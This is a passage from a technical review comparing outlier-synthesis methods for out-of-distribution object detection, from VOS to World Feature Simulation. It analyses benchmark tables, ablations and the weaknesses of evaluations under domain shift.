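|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 56.89 | 56.89 (energy) | 47.53 ± 2.9 |
| VOC | OpenImages | 58.69 | 57.41 (CSI) | 51.33 ± 1.6 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 60.06 | 47.10 (CSI) | 44.27 ± 2.0 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 54.97 | 37.06 (CSI) | 35.54 ± 1.7 |

VOS clearly beat the plain energy score in all four tests, but its advantage over the best rival is less certain. The paper's headline improvement of 9.36 points comes from the first row. In the last row, its lead over CSI, which adds a side task of recognising rotated images, is smaller than the standard deviation of VOS's result.

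VOS did not reduce accuracy on known objects. On VOC, known-class mAP was 48.9 with VOS and 48.7 without it. On BDD100K, it was 31.3 with VOS and 31.2 without it. CSI lowered mAP by about half a point on each dataset.

The BDD100K tests are probably easier to pass without recognising anything about the objects. Their known objects come from driving scenes and their unknown objects from everyday photographs, so a score based only on the general look of a picture would do well. The VOC tests are somewhat fairer because VOC also consists of everyday photographs.

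With BDD100K as the training set, replacing ResNet-50 with RegNetX-4.0GF lowered VOS's FPR95 by about eight points, to 36.61 on COCO and 27.24 on OpenImages. This improvement is much larger than VOS's lead over CSI, but Du and colleagues did not report results for other methods with RegNetX, so the fair comparison is still the one with ResNet-50.

After training on BDD100K, VOS also produced 25% more boxes on unknown objects than an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The paper doesn't specify which images of unknown objects this figure comes from. If it holds for COCO, then for every 100 boxes from the ordinary detector, 60 of which the plain energy score accepts as known, VOS would produce 125 and accept 55. FPR95 falls by about a quarter, but the number of unknown objects accepted as known would fall by only about 8%.

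### Do the Gaussians matter?

Du and colleagues also tried other ways of making outliers, with VOC as training data and COCO as the source of unknown objects. One used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. Another used negative proposals, which are regions that don't match any labelled object.

| Source of outliers | AUROC | Known-class mAP |
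|---|---|---|
| VOS | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 85.98 | 48.5 |
| None (plain energy score) | 83.69 | 48.7 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.67 | 48.5 |
| Negative proposals most likely to be background | 77.26 | 48.5 |
| Known features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 | 48.7 |
| Known features plus trained noise | 66.67 | 48.6 |
| Random negative proposals | 66.03 | 48.5 |
| All negative proposals | 63.45 | 48.1 |
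| Pixel mixtures of two known objects | 61.23 and 63.99 | 44.3 and 46.9 |

Most of these are worse than using no outliers. Outliers that stay close to known features evidently do the most harm. Du and colleagues likewise consider negative proposals too similar to the known objects. Mixing the pixels of known objects even reduced accuracy on the known categories.

In the second row, noise that ignores where the known categories lie achieves almost half of VOS's gain over the plain energy score (2.3 of 5.0 points). The rest may come from the Gaussian models, but the standard deviation of VOS's AUROC is 1.2 points, and the paper reports none for the noise result. These figures support training on artificial feature vectors more strongly than they support VOS's rule for choosing them.

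Real outliers did a little better. When Du and colleagues trained on OpenImages pictures with Outlier Exposure instead, AUROC on COCO rose to 90.18.

They also varied the loss while keeping the virtual unknowns the same. FPR95 is again on COCO images:

| Loss | VOC: FPR95 | VOC: mAP | BDD100K: FPR95 | BDD100K: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, learned weights (VOS) | 47.53 | 48.9 | 44.27 | 31.3 |
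| Logistic, all weights equal to 1 | 51.59 | 48.9 | 49.25 | 30.9 |
| Squared hinge | 49.75 | 46.5 | 54.29 | 29.5 |
| Virtual unknowns as an extra category | 65.25 | 47.0 | 52.98 | 30.1 |

The squared hinge loss comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it with real outlier images. It penalises known objects with an energy above one limit and outliers with an energy below another, and users have to choose both limits. On VOC its FPR95 is within the normal variation of VOS, but its mAP is more than two points lower. Adding an "unknown" category to the classifier instead did worst on VOC. Du and colleagues explain that the extra category makes classification harder.

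They describe their loss as free of hyperparameters. That is fair for the formula, but users of the method still have to choose β, the queue length, the starting point and the number of draws to keep. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered known-class mAP from 48.7 to 36.4 and made the score for unknowns almost useless. Keeping the ten least likely draws per category rather than one lowered AUROC from 83.41 to 74.33, although by the Gaussian calculation all ten lie at least 34 from the average. Chance probably explains part of this drop, because AUROC rose and fell irregularly for the numbers of draws in between.

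### Known objects in altered images

The VOS paper does not test whether the detector still accepts known objects under covariate shift alone. The known objects in the main tests come from the training dataset. In the instructions Du and colleagues published with their code, every evaluation command for detectors sets the level of image corruption to zero.

When Du and colleagues tested β, the queue length and the other settings, they added speckle noise to VOC validation images and counted these images as out-of-distribution. A setting therefore looked better if it led the detector to reject more objects in the noisy images, even though these objects belong to known categories.

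With the adopted settings, FPR95 in this test was 54.69%, so VOS rejected about 45% of detections on noisy images and 5% on clean ones. In ODU-OD, most of the rejections on noisy images would be errors, like rejecting the foggy car.

This is the paper's most direct evidence about unseen domains, and it is discouraging but limited. The paper gives no figure for a detector without VOS on the noisy images, so VOS may not have made the results worse. The noise may also have caused some of the rejected boxes to be badly placed or wrongly labelled. Even so, choosing settings in this way favours a detector that treats unfamiliar appearance as a sign of an unknown object.

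### Later tests and the Gaussian assumption

VOS also did well in its original tests on image classification. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it lowered average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from the plain energy score's 33.01 to 24.87. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found almost no advantage in a later benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*, which shares two of VOS's four authors. They trained each method three times and separated unknown images that resemble the known ones ("near") from those that don't ("far"). The table shows AUROC.

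| Training data | Near: VOS | Near: energy | Far: VOS | Far: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.70 | 87.58 | 90.83 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.93 | 80.91 | 81.32 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.51 | 82.50 | 91.00 | 90.86 |

The gain is noticeable only on the far images for CIFAR-100. The benchmark doesn't test object detectors, so it doesn't overturn the results on VOC and BDD100K. But it suggests that the gains depend on the network and training recipe, and can vanish when someone else sets up the comparison.

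The Gaussian model is one possible cause. In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, called it "a strong and restrictive assumption". Their method, NPOS, makes no assumption about the shape of a category. It finds the known vectors whose k-th nearest neighbour is farthest away, makes several candidates from each by adding random noise, and keeps the candidate farthest from the known vectors.

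For a classifier trained on 100 ImageNet categories, NPOS had a lower average FPR95 (5.76) than VOS (19.16) or the plain energy score (19.27). But NPOS also trains the network to group each category tightly around its centre, so the improvement doesn't come from better sampling alone. In the OpenOOD benchmark, on unknown images that resemble the known classes, NPOS scored lower than VOS for CIFAR-100 (78.35 against 80.93) and ImageNet-200 (79.40 against 82.51), but higher for CIFAR-10. Dropping the Gaussian therefore doesn't guarantee better results on unknown objects that look like known ones.

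Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, found that VOS can also make detection worse. They compared a classifier trained with VOS to the same classifier trained without virtual unknowns, scoring both with energy. In flagging unfamiliar dog breeds, VOS raised AUROC from 88.35 to 99.25. When the classifier was trained on intact industrial products and had to flag defective ones, VOS lowered AUROC from 94.86 to 80.37 and raised FPR95 from 27.69 to 70.77.

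Their own method, GCOS, starts at a category's average and moves in directions in which its known vectors hardly vary. It stops at a distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those measured for known vectors held back for calibration. With this rule and a different loss, GCOS scored 99.55 on the dogs and 95.61 on the defects. VOS already scores so high on the dogs that little improvement is possible, and on the defects GCOS scores less than a point higher than using no virtual unknowns.

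A plot of the features in the same study shows some categories as round clusters and others as elongated ones, which a single covariance matrix shared by all categories would fit poorly. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two and can distort shapes, so this is only weak evidence that the Gaussian is the problem. NPOS and GCOS replace the Gaussian with another fixed rule, while other successors to VOS train a network to produce the unknown features.

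## Learned generators of unknown features

VOS can place virtual unknowns only at the edge of a Gaussian around each category's average. Later methods drop this restriction, some by fitting a more flexible model to the known features and others by distorting real features. The generated features must differ from those of known objects, but not too much, because training a detector to tell cars from random noise does little to help it recognize a deer as unknown.

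### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network that can run in both directions. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, call their method Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS). Run forwards, their flow f turns a known object's feature vector l into a vector z that should follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the original vector is then

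p(l) = p(z) · |det J|, where z = f(l),

and J is the matrix of derivatives of f, which corrects for stretching. For example, if a flow on single numbers computes z = (l − 3)/2, a feature of 7 becomes z = 2. The standard Gaussian density at 2 is 0.054 and the derivative is ½, so the density at 7 is 0.027.

Training raises the density that the flow assigns to the known vectors of all categories together. FFS then draws 200 random values of z, runs the flow backwards to get 200 feature vectors, and keeps the least likely one as a virtual unknown. Even this vector is not arbitrary noise, because it comes from a model of real features. FFS uses the same energy score and logistic loss as VOS.

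A joint density fixes one flaw of VOS. In the earlier example with two categories, VOS could use a draw for "car" that lay among the pedestrians. A flow gives that position a high density, so FFS would not select it. The joint density does not help with the deer halfway between the two categories, because the combined density there is still about 27 times the density at the rim.

With a RegNetX-4.0GF network trained on VOC, FFS had an FPR95 of 44.15 on COCO and 45.08 on OpenImages, compared with 47.77 and 48.33 for VOS. The paper's reported gains of 7.58% and 6.73% are relative reductions, equivalent to 3.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

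A second comparison in the paper lists VOS at 48.22 and 52.74, with the FFS figures unchanged. The two OpenImages results for VOS differ by 4.4 points, more than FFS's lead in the main comparison.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, in which they kept the Gaussians of VOS but discarded any sample that was more likely under another category's Gaussian. This lowered FPR95 to 45.59 and 47.96, a little under two thirds of the gain from FFS in that comparison. But it tripled the training time to 7.4 hours, whereas FFS took 2.2, so speed is part of the case for the flow. The type of flow matters too, since two of the four they tested, NICE and GIN, did no better than VOS on COCO.

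### Nearest neighbours

NPOS adds noise to the most isolated known vectors and keeps the result farthest from the other known vectors, without modeling the density. In the VOS ablations, adding noise to ordinary known vectors was among the worst options, so much of NPOS's benefit must come from its choice of starting points and its final filter.

Tao and colleagues also changed the classification loss, to one that groups each category tightly. They tested the two changes separately on a classifier for 100 ImageNet categories, with these average FPR95 values:

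| Sampling | Ordinary loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (VOS) | 19.16 | 15.08 |
| Nearest neighbours (NPOS) | 17.94 | 5.76 |

Changing only the sampling adds 1.2 points, changing only the loss adds 4.1, and changing both adds 13.4. This may be because an isolated vector reliably marks the edge of a category only if the category is compact.

NPOS's advantage over Gaussian sampling is much smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet categories. With the grouping loss, Gaussian sampling has an FPR95 of 41.32 and NPOS has 37.93, and their AUROC is nearly equal. NPOS is about seven points worse on two of the four sets of unknown images, both of scenes. These classifiers also start from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary detector.

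### A variational autoencoder with a way back

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses its input into a mean and a spread, draws a random code from the Gaussian they define, and decodes it into an output. Wu and Deng, in *Discriminating Known from Unknown Objects via Structure-Enhanced Recurrent Variational AutoEncoder*, added two VAEs and an edge filter to Faster R-CNN. Their method, SR-VAE, creates virtual unknowns with only one of these parts, which works on the whole feature map F:

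1. It attaches the label "known" to every cell of F and encodes the result.
2. It switches the label to "unknown" and decodes, which gives a new map O.
3. It encodes O and decodes it with the label "known" again, which gives a map F′ that should match F.

The detector then pools vectors from O inside the same boxes it uses for F, so every proposal gets a virtual unknown as a counterpart. The training loss is

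L = L_in + 0.001 (L_cycle − L_dis) + 0.1 L_uncertainty.

L_in contains the ordinary detection losses, and L_uncertainty is the logistic loss on the energy score. L_dis measures how far O and its class predictions are from F and its class predictions. It has a minus sign, so training increases this distance. Random noise would also make the distance large, but F can't be recovered from noise, so L_cycle, the average absolute difference between F and F′, penalises it. Without L_cycle, FPR95 rises by about 3.8 points.

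However, O can be unrealistic even if F can be recovered from it. Reversing the sign of every entry in F would give a map that is far from F and still allows F to be recovered perfectly, but that map might not resemble any real object.

The other VAE turns a known object's vector into a slightly different copy, feeds that copy back in, and repeats this until it has three copies. L_in includes a small penalty if the detector classifies the copies differently from the original. FPR95 was 37.24 with one copy and 32.23 with three, and using five or seven brought no further gain.

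The edge filter is a Laplacian of Gaussian, a 9-by-9 grid of weights with −40 at its centre and mostly positive values further out. The weights sum to zero, so the filter gives no response in uniform areas and a strong one at abrupt changes. The detector combines this response with the original map before it proposes boxes. This is the only part of SR-VAE still used after training.

If fog added the same amount to every cell of the feature map, the filter would cancel it. But if fog halved the contrast, the filter's response would halve too, so edges alone don't make a car in fog look like one in clear weather.

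### Blurring features and restoring them

A diffusion model is a network trained to reverse a process that adds noise to its training data in small steps. In *Deep Feature Deblurring Diffusion for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects*, Wu, Chen and Deng (2023) introduced DFDD, which replaces the noise with blur.

Blurring replaces each cell of the feature map with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. In a single row, weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turn the values 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 into 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. The peak stays in the same place but is less distinct. DFDD blurs the map five times, with a width σ that grows from 0.1 to 0.8 cells, and takes its virtual unknowns from the result.

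For Gaussian blurs, the squares of the widths add up, so the total blur is about 1.15 cells. The paper adds the five widths themselves, which would give 2.25 cells.

DFDD's blur is a fixed local average with nothing learned, so its output can't become noise, and unlike Gaussian sampling, it can't produce negative entries from non-negative ones. A learned network then restores the lost detail step by step. Its output serves as a second version of the known objects, and training penalises the detector for classifying the two versions differently. DFDD also subtracts the blurred map from the original and gives the detector this difference, which is mostly fine detail, as extra input.

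Wu and colleagues argue that a good virtual unknown should keep some of the image's content but make its category hard to recognise. When they used standard noise instead of blur, FPR95 on VOC and COCO was 54.79, 7.3 points worse than VOS. They suspect that noise destroys the structure of the features and puts them too far from the boundary.

The shape of the energy score may be another reason why blur works. Energy is concave, so a cut-off on it can reject a region between the known categories but not the region surrounding them, where VOS places its virtual unknowns. Blur mixes features with those around them, which probably moves different categories closer together, towards a region that the cut-off can reject. This argument isn't in the paper, and it is only approximate because there are layers between the map and the final vector.

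Blur is a risky choice for unseen domains. DFDD trains the detector to treat a car without fine detail as unknown, but fog and motion blur also remove fine detail.

### Changing the content but keeping the style

A Fourier transform describes a feature map as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *Modulated Phase Diffusor* (Wu and Deng, 2024) follows earlier work in treating amplitude as the style of an image and phase as its content. Its method, MPD, smooths the phase four times. A network then produces a new phase in four steps, trained with a loss that favors phases further from the original.

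MPD restores the original amplitude after every step, which keeps the virtual unknown tied to the image. The same network, with a learned scale and shift, also recovers a version of the known features. Using a separate network for this recovery raised FPR95 by about 5.9 points, possibly because of overfitting.

This is an attractive idea for ODU-OD. If the virtual unknowns have the same style as the known objects, the detector can't learn to separate them by style, so it may be less likely to reject a car just because the image looks different.

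The smoothing is questionable because the published formula averages phases as ordinary numbers, although they are angles. For example, 179° and −179° point in almost the same direction, but their numerical average is 0°, which is the opposite direction.

### The results side by side

The table shows FPR95 for detectors based on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network. Only the VOS result includes a standard deviation over several runs. SIREN, which generates no features, is included for comparison.

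| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages | mAP on VOC / BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS (2022) | 47.53 ± 2.9 | 51.33 ± 1.6 | 44.27 ± 2.0 | 35.54 ± 1.7 | 48.9 / 31.3 |
| SIREN, nearest-neighbour score (2022) | 47.45 | 50.38 | – | – | – |
| FFS (2023) | 43.12 | – | – | – | 51.7 / – |
| SR-VAE (2023) | 42.17 | 46.26 | 32.23 | 21.81 | 49.4 / 31.5 |
| DFDD (2023) | 41.34 | 44.52 | 30.71 | 22.67 | 49.2 / 31.4 |
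| MPD (2024) | 41.28 | 46.45 | 37.24 | 26.76 | 49.2 / 31.4 |

All four generators improve on VOS by more than its standard deviation in every test they share. But on VOC with COCO, the gains are only 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations, which is weak evidence because each new method has a single reported result. The gains on VOC with OpenImages are at least three standard deviations, and those on BDD100K range from 3.5 to 8.

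The ranking of the generators is much less certain. SR-VAE and DFDD are within two points of each other in every column, and each is ahead in at least one. MPD is the newest, but on BDD100K it is four to seven points behind both. FFS has a known-class mAP more than two points above that of the other methods with the same network, so its training may have differed in more than the generator.

The gains are largest on BDD100K, but the unknown objects in that test don't come from driving scenes. Kumar and colleagues ran a different BDD100K test with unknown objects from nuImages, another driving dataset. The plain energy score had an FPR95 of 81.62 there, compared with 60.06 on COCO, and FFS lowered it only to 76.68. The training data also differed, so the scenes may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that the low figures in the table depend partly on the unknown images looking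 different overall from the driving images.

This could also explain MPD's weaker results on BDD100K, though nobody has checked. If MPD makes the detector rely less on style, the detector loses information that is useful in this test.

A detector with a low FPR95 may still fail to find unknown objects. DFDD and MPD were also added to OpenDet, a detector with an "unknown" label, and tested on images with 60 unknown COCO categories. DFDD lowered the absolute open-set error by 9%, from 18,250 to 16,668, and MPD did almost as well. Average precision for unknown objects rose from 4.36% to just over 5% with either method, so the detector was still very poor at finding them and labelling them correctly.

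### How much of the gain comes from synthesis?

SR-VAE, DFDD and MPD all change the detector in other ways too. Their ablations show the FPR95 with only the virtual unknowns, before the edge filter, extra detail or restored copies:

| Method | Test | VOS | Virtual unknowns only | Full method | Share of gain from virtual unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-VAE | BDD100K, COCO | 44.27 | 39.06 | 32.23 | 43% |
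| DFDD | BDD100K, COCO | 44.27 | 40.04 | 30.71 | 31% |
| MPD | VOC, COCO | 47.53 | 44.15 | 41.28 | 54% |

Better virtual unknowns thus account for roughly a third to a half of the improvement over VOS. MPD's gain of 3.4 points is close to VOS's normal variation. The main comparisons omit a useful control in which VOS gets the same additions but keeps its Gaussian samples. Wu and colleagues did try blurring VOS's training images, but this lowered FPR95 by less than two points.

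Some methods don't use synthetic features. SAFE (2023) trains on perturbed versions of known inputs. SIREN, one of Du's methods in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), reshapes the feature space by placing feature vectors on a sphere. It scores a new object either by its distance to the nearest known vectors or by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical analogue of a Gaussian.

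With the distance score, SIREN matches VOS on FPR95 without using virtual unknowns. Its AUROC on OpenImages after training on VOC is 88.80, slightly above DFDD (88.65), MPD (88.03) and SR-VAE (87.89). Switching to the von Mises–Fisher score raises its FPR95 on COCO from 47.45 to 64.68. The choice of score can therefore affect detection more than the choice of generator used in training.

The training loss has a similarly large effect. When Kumar and colleagues kept their flow but replaced the logistic loss with one that pushes the class probabilities of virtual unknowns towards equality, FPR95 rose from 44.15 to 52.83. So synthesis probably helps, at least on BDD100K, but much of the difference between these methods is unrelated to where their virtual unknowns lie.

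### Too near or too far

Suppose a single number describes each object. Known objects lie between 0 and 3, and a real unknown object lies at 5. If the virtual unknowns lie at 10, the detector can separate them from known objects with a boundary anywhere between 3 and 10, so it may accept the object at 5 as known. If they lie at 2, the detector is trained to give opposite answers for almost identical objects, and it starts to reject known ones.

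Virtual unknowns that are too near the known objects' features and ones that are too far away can both raise FPR95, so a single FPR95 value can't distinguish the two errors. If virtual unknowns worsen the scores of known objects, the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects becomes more lenient, and more unknown objects pass. The only evidence of which error occurred is how FPR95 changes when the distance is varied.

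DFDD offers a simple way to do this, because more blur moves the virtual unknowns further from the originals. With BDD100K as training data and COCO as the unknown images, the width of the last blur had this effect:

| Width of last blur | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 36.65 | 34.02 | 30.71 | 32.43 |
| AUROC | 89.67 | 90.48 | 90.74 | 90.56 |
| Known-class mAP | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

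The evidence against too little blur is fairly good, since FPR95 falls by six points as blur increases from 0.4 to 0.8. The evidence against too much blur is weaker, since FPR95 then rises by 1.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of VOS in the same test. The poor results with noise support the idea that virtual unknowns can be too far away, but noise changes their structure as well as their distance.

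These tests also make the main results look slightly better than they should. For the blur width, the number of steps and all three loss weights, DFDD uses the value with the lowest FPR95 on COCO, and the main table reports results on the same dataset. If the COCO results guided these choices, real unknown objects influenced the method even though it never trained on them.

In FFS, too, drawing more samples before keeping the least likely one improved detection at first and then stopped helping. Kumar and colleagues think the selected sample eventually lies too far from the known distribution. Keeping more of the same 200 samples made detection worse, because some of them lay well inside that distribution.

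They also tried to place virtual unknowns directly at the boundary by lowering the density of the samples step by step until their average density matched that of the least likely known object. Even the best version did worse than keeping an unlikely sample, which puts some virtual unknowns near the boundary and others further out. There may therefore be no single ideal distance from the boundary.

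A boundary set at the right distance for clear days may still reject a car in fog as unknown. The main experiments with FFS, SR-VAE, DFDD and MPD can't reveal this error because their known test objects come from the same dataset as the training images.

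## World Feature Simulation: synthesis built for unseen domains

Wu and Deng designed their 2025 generator, World Feature Simulation (WFS), for detectors that have to work in unseen domains, and introduced the ODU-OD task along with it. Like their earlier generators, WFS makes virtual unknowns out of known-object features. Unlike them, it first uses two extra networks to add context to the image features and keeps typical features of known objects in a learned store. It then derives the unknown features from these typical ones.

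Wu and Deng name the parts after human faculties:

| Name in the paper | Engineering equivalent |
|---|---|
| Multi-level perception | A Mamba network and a graph network that add context to the features |
| Memory recorder | A codebook, which is a list of learned vectors |
| Imagination bank | The codebook after a learned transformation |
| Unknown-feature generator | A variational encoder followed by a gated recurrent network |

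The supplement also connects WFS with world models, networks that predict how an environment will change, for instance after a driver brakes. In this comparison, unknown objects are the future to be predicted. WFS, however, works on single photographs, without actions or later frames, and its "steps" are rounds of computation on the same image. The cognitive vocabulary reflects where the idea came from, but it adds nothing to the equations and makes the method sound closer to human imagination than the equations justify.

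### Context and memory

Mamba reads the cells of the feature map as a sequence and carries a running summary from cell to cell. With single numbers in place of vectors, its central step is

s_t = a·s_{t−1} + b·x_t,

where x_t is the feature of the current cell and s_t the summary. If a stays at 0.9, a cell from ten steps earlier still has 35% of its original weight. If a stays at 0.5, it has only 0.1%. Mamba computes a and b from the current cell, so it can learn which information to keep. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas full attention compares every cell with every other, which means about 5.8 million pairs on a map of 60 by 40 cells.

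The graph network represents relations between parts of the image by treating the parts as nodes, linking them, and updating each node with a mixture of its neighbours' features. The vector for a wheel can then include information about the car body above it.

Both networks make sense for unseen domains, because fog or a painted style changes colours and textures more than it changes the arrangement of wheels, windows and road. But context can also mislead, since a deer standing between two parked cars has the same surroundings as a car would.

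The codebook contains a fixed number of vectors, called codewords, which training adjusts until they capture recurring fragments of known objects. WFS uses this memory in two ways: to enhance the detector's own features, and as raw material for the virtual unknowns. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection*, write out a similar memory for a later method. Their network gives each cell x a share θ_xk in each codeword S_k, with the shares adding up to 1, and collects the weighted differences

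V_k = Σ_x θ_xk (F_x − S_k),

where F_x is the cell's feature. It rescales the result, passes it through a linear layer, sends it back to the cells according to their shares, and merges it with the original features. The formula in WFS may differ, but any memory of this kind pulls features towards what the network has seen before.

A simplified example shows why that is both useful and risky. Suppose one number describes each object, with a codeword at 0 for clear-day cars and another at 10 for pedestrians. The memory replaces each feature with a weighted average of the codewords, where each codeword's weight is proportional to exp(−distance²/20) and distance is measured from the feature to that codeword.

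| Object | Original feature | From memory alone | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in fog | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Deer | −4 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The memory moves the foggy car closer to the clear-day cars, as it should, but it also moves the deer almost exactly onto them. Even in the equal mix, the deer ends up slightly closer to a clear-day car than the foggy car does, although it started farther away. A memory can therefore hide a semantic shift while reducing the effects of covariate shift. WFS needs its virtual unknowns to counteract this.

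### From memory to an unknown feature

To make the imagination bank I, WFS applies a "modulator" with two learned parameters, γ and β, to the memory M. These are the usual symbols for a scale and a shift:

I = γ ⊙ M + β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, a codeword (2, 1) with γ = (0.5, −1) and β = (0, 3) becomes (1, 2).

If all codewords share the same γ and β, this operation scales and shifts the whole set together, so two codewords with equal values in some entry will still have equal values there afterwards. The formula also doesn't make the result resemble an unknown object. For example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the imagination bank is a copy of the memory.

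WFS then uses a variational encoder like the ones in SR-VAE. If the encoder predicts a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1 for an entry, a random draw of 1.5 gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.55. WFS obtains two sets of features this way, Z and G. The supplement's diagram shows memory and imagination as the generator's inputs, but not how each contributes to Z and G.

The recurrent network then builds the unknown feature S over N rounds. In each round t it computes

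u_t = σ(W₁ ∗ Z_t + W₂ ∗ G_t + W₃ ∗ S_{t−1} + b_u),

g_t = σ(W₄ ∗ Z_t + W₅ ∗ G_t + W₆ ∗ S_{t−1} + b_g),

Ŝ_t = tanh(W₇ ∗ Z_t + W₈ ∗ (g_t ⊙ S_{t−1} + (1 − g_t) ⊙ G_t)),

S_t = (1 − u_t) ⊙ S_{t−1} + u_t ⊙ Ŝ_t.

Each W stands for learned weights and each b for a learned constant. The sigmoid σ keeps the two gates, u and g, between 0 and 1. Gate g controls how much of the previous feature is replaced by G. The network combines the resulting mixture with Z to make a candidate, Ŝ, and gate u controls how far to move towards the candidate.

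For example, a single entry might have S = 0.6, Z = 0.5 and G = −0.4, with g = 0.25, u = 0.5 and W₇ = W₈ = 1. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15. The candidate is tanh(0.35) ≈ 0.34, and the new value is 0.47, halfway between 0.6 and 0.34. Two more rounds with the same inputs and gates give 0.39 and 0.34.

WFS is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for text and other sequences, with one change. The ordinary unit uses its second gate only to erase part of the old state, but WFS also fills the erased part with G. Over several rounds, the network can adjust its gates to what it has produced so far, which a single scale and shift can't do.

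If S starts between −1 and 1, the equations keep it there, because each new S is a weighted average of the old S and a candidate that the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, limits to the same range. Real features in a Faster R-CNN network typically have no negative entries and no upper limit. A detector might therefore learn to recognise virtual unknowns by their range of values, just as it could use the negative entries in VOS as a shortcut. Later layers may remove this difference, but the four equations do not.

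### The losses and the test-time score

The recurrent network could just as well learn to reproduce cars. Only the losses push it towards something else. The overall objective has the form

L = L_detection + α (L_im + L_unk + L_dis) + λ L_uncertainty,

with α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 as the best values in the supplement. SR-VAE used the same two weights for its corresponding losses.

Wu and Deng call the three terms in brackets contrastive losses. Such losses make some pairs of features more similar and others less so. A common version, which Zhang and Wu's 2026 method also uses, is

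−log [exp(s_own/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)],

where s_k is the similarity between a feature and reference vector k, s_own is the similarity to the reference it should match, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.1 and two references, similarities of 0.8 to the right one and 0.5 to the other give a loss of 0.05. Equal similarities give 0.69. In WFS, the contrastive losses are meant to make the synthetic features deviate from known objects.

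The uncertainty loss then trains a score to separate known features from virtual unknowns, as in VOS and SR-VAE. At test time, WFS no longer uses the generator; it computes an uncertainty score for each box and compares it with a threshold.

So a foggy car's score still has to pass a threshold, as it does with VOS. The published training procedure samples images from the source dataset without altering their weather or style, so WFS is not directly trained to recognise known objects under covariate shift. If the car's score stays high enough in fog, the cause must be the context networks, the memory, or a boundary that happens to include foggy cars. This is the weakest part of the argument that WFS suits unseen domains, because the loss in the formula above would suit a method for ordinary OOD object detection equally well.

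### Paintings in place of weather

For the ODU-OD tests, Wu and Deng used Clipstyler to render the test images from ordinary OOD object detection in the styles "Acrylic", "Purple-Brush" and "Sketch".

Clipstyler restyles a picture to match a short text. It uses CLIP, which turns both pictures and texts into vectors. Clipstyler alters the picture so that its vector moves in the same direction as the one from the text vector for "photo" to the text vector for the style's name. A separate loss keeps the content recognisable. The supplement lists the three styles but gives no other settings, and its reference for Clipstyler leads to *CLIP the Gap*, a paper on a different method. Anyone rebuilding the test images will therefore have to guess the other settings.

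The restyled images have an advantage over a test that compares driving photographs with everyday photographs. If known and unknown objects both appear as sketches, a detector can't use style to tell them apart. For BDD100K, the scenes still differ, since a sketch of a motorway doesn't look like a sketch of a kitchen.

But restyling a picture as an acrylic painting is a poor way to simulate fog. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and darkness removes information in a way that no restyling program would. A different camera changes the viewpoint and the apparent size of objects. Clipstyler leaves the objects where they were and changes mostly colours, strokes and textures. Good results on its pictures would be evidence of robustness to artistic style, but testing on night-time street scenes would still be needed.

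The supplement describes the restyled images as the test data of the ordinary task, which presumably includes the known objects. If so, the FPR95 threshold is also a problem, because it comes from known objects in the new style, and a developer following the ODU-OD rules can't set it that way.

In the earlier invented fog example, FPR95 measured in fog would automatically use the looser cut-off, so the result would not show that the clear-day cut-off rejects 44% of foggy cars. If the known objects instead kept their original style, a detector could score well by treating every sketch as unknown. Neither version measures how many restyled known objects the detector rejects at a cut-off fixed in advance.

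### Four in five still pass

The supplement reports FPR95 for different values of the two loss weights:

| α (contrastive losses) | λ (uncertainty loss) | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 80.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 81.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 80.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 81.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 80.77 |

Wu and Deng don't specify which training set, set of unknown images or style these numbers come from. The numbers are most likely from the restyled images, because Wu and Deng's earlier generators had FPR95 values between about 22 and 46 on ordinary photographs.

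At the best setting, the detector accepts about 80% of unknown detections as known. An uninformative score would accept 95%, so WFS is only a small improvement. If the detector produces 1,000 boxes on known objects and 1,000 on unknown ones, it flags 50 of the first group and 198 of the second as unknown, and about four out of five flags are right. A street would more realistically have fewer unknown objects. If only 100 boxes are on unknown objects and 1,000 are still on known ones, the detector flags about 20 unknown objects and 50 known ones, so fewer than three in ten flags are right.

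Whether 80% is an achievement depends on how other methods do on the same pictures. It would be a large improvement if VOS scored 92% there, and no improvement at all if VOS scored 80%. The paper's abstract claims significant gains over baselines on all four tasks. The supplement contains none of the comparisons behind that claim:

- It has no baseline results on the restyled images, and no AUROC or separate results for the three styles.
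- It has no figures for the ordinary OOD, open-set or weather tests.
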